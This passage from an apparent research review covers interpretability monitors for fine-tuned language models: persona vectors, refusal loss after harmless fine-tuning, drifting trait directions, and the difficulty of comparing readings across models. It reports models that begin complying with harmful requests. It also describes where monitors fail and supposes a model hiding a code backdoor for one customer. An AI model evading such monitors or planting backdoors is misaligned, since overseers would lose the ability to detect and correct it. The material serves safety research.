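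### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits that researchers can extract automatically from a description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. A model answers the same questions under a prompt that brings out a trait, such as sycophancy, and under one that suppresses it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the two prompts' average hidden states over the remaining answers. The vector therefore describes the model's state while it writes an answer, whereas Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions describe its state just before it starts.

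Developers can use persona vectors to steer a model, monitor fine-tuning or filter training data. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces, and subtracting them suppresses the shifts. The "evil" direction in the table of monitors is a persona vector. It produces many false alarms, so movement along it warrants the same caution as a rise in a persona feature.

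### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputes the refusal direction during instruction tuning of several models and finds that it turns away from the original direction in every model, especially early in training.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on the model's weights instead of its hidden states. They argue that safe behaviour is sensitive to weight changes along only a few directions. Training on an unrelated task may start almost at right angles to these directions, but its path curves towards them. Under their assumptions, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage to safe behaviour grows with the square of that movement. Early in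 training, doubling the time would then multiply the damage by about 16.

A test of part of the theory, in models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly distinguished datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but with LoRA it did not.

The most detailed evidence on hidden states comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless datasets of instructions, code, mathematics and medical questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

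For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured separation as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They measured it at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, where the model begins its answer.

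At the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97 to 113% of its original size in every fine-tuned model. At the end of the template, the median was 38% in the models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. In the models with weakened refusals, the representations of harmful requests had moved at this position towards those of harmless requests, which stayed in place. These models could still represent a request as harmful but begin to answer it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and locates the disruption in late feed-forward layers, between the representation of harm and the refusal.

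A general distance would not have shown this contrast. In the models with weakened refusals, the hidden states at the end of the request moved considerably, by a median of 0.54 times the gap between the harmful and harmless averages, but the separation between the two groups didn't shrink. This result is a little weaker on requests from new sources, where these models kept a median of 84% of the separation.

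In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation at the end of the template had already fallen to a median of 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, and it was 45% after all 200. This doesn't support the slow start that Springer and colleagues' theory implies, but the theory covers only a short initial period of unspecified length.

### Directions that change their meaning

A projection is informative only if the direction still represents the same thing in the fine-tuned model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that what a direction represents can change even when the weights stay the same. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. To make the classifier more robust, they included training examples from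 conversations in which the model had to answer every question with the opposite of the truth.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which an assistant makes mystical claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, on questions about those topics, the classifier scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model answered 78% of these questions correctly before the conversation and none after it. Results on general science questions hardly changed, so a check using only those questions would have missed the effect. After this conversation, pushing the hidden states along a direction that normally favours "yes" answers made the model say "no" more often.

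The effect was clear in the 27-billion-parameter model and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter one, while the 4-billion-parameter model changed little. Lampinen and colleagues note that the small model may simply be worse at using a long conversation. If the pattern does reflect size, directions could look more dependable in small models than they are in large ones.

Monitors that always use the same short, neutral prompts avoid changes caused by a long conversation, but fine-tuning could still change what a direction represents. In Cao and colleagues' data on models with weakened refusals, the original classifier detected 38% of the separation at the end of the template, while a classifier retrained on each fine-tuned model detected 67%. So nearly half of the apparent loss arose because the information had moved to a different direction.

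Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. But the earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. So a direction can still steer a model after it has become a poor measure of movement. With a cosine of 0.3, a movement of 3 along the new direction registers as only 0.9 along the old one. It is therefore worth extracting the direction again after fine-tuning, reporting its cosine with the original, and checking that both steer the model as expected.

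### Traits missing from the list

Seven traits can't cover everything that might go wrong. A model could learn to insert a hidden flaw into code for one customer without becoming less honest or more power-seeking on neutral prompts. Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden backdoors or models that recognise an evaluation. Researchers may also be unable to extract a direction for a trait they do list. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard method fails, although researchers can sometimes use a vector from a related fine-tuned model instead.

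The list of traits doesn't have to be complete to detect emergent misalignment, because the change is so broad. Tracking only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility caught at least as many dangerous checkpoints as tracking all seven traits. Tracking harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking seems just as sensible, but it missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama. A short list that works in one model can also fail in another.

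A simple safeguard is to measure how much of the movement the listed directions leave out. If $\Delta=\mu_Y-\mu_X$ and the columns of $D$ are the trait directions, that remainder is

$$\Delta_{\text{rest}}=\Delta-D\,(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top\Delta$$

Some of the change normally falls outside the trait directions, because any fine-tune teaches the model something unrelated to the traits. If this remainder is much larger than after a comparable harmless fine-tune, researchers can convert it into words or examine the change with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

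### Equal projections in different models

Researchers who extract a direction from a model of width 4,096 must extract it again for one of width 5,120, and the new direction may capture the trait more or less cleanly. The same movement can also have different effects in models of the same width. In Nghiem and colleagues' steering tests, shifting hidden states by half their typical length left at least 90% of answers coherent in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but Gemma's answers stayed that coherent only with shifts up to half that size.

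Cao and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen3 show how hard it is to translate a reading into behaviour. All three models had the same LoRA recipe, and the table covers only the fine-tunes that weakened refusal:

| Model | Harmful requests complied with, before | After | Separation kept at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 23–34% | 44–53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 13–36% | 35–49% |
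| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 13–22% | 57–76% |

The middle model lost the most separation and the largest lost the least, so there is no steady trend with size. Similar losses can also accompany different changes in behaviour across models. Some fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42 to 50% of the separation, less than any in the last row, but complied with at most 8 percentage points more harmful requests than before. Separation was a much better guide to compliance among fine-tunes of the same model. Those that kept less of it generally complied with more harmful requests, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93.

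Expressing shifts in standard deviations corrects for differences in scale, but not for differences in how strongly a direction affects behaviour. One way to correct for the latter is to steer each original model and measure how large a push produces a given change in behaviour. Suppose a push of 4 along the misalignment direction makes 20% of a small model's answers misaligned, while a large model needs a push of 12. A shift of 3 after fine-tuning is then 75% of the way to that point in the small model and 25% in the large one. This conversion is only approximate, because steering adds the same vector to every token, whereas fine-tuning can move some prompts much farther than others. Cao and colleagues found such differences at the end of the template in models with weakened refusals. Harmful requests that the models answered had moved 61% of the way towards the average for harmless requests,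 while those they still refused had moved 38%.
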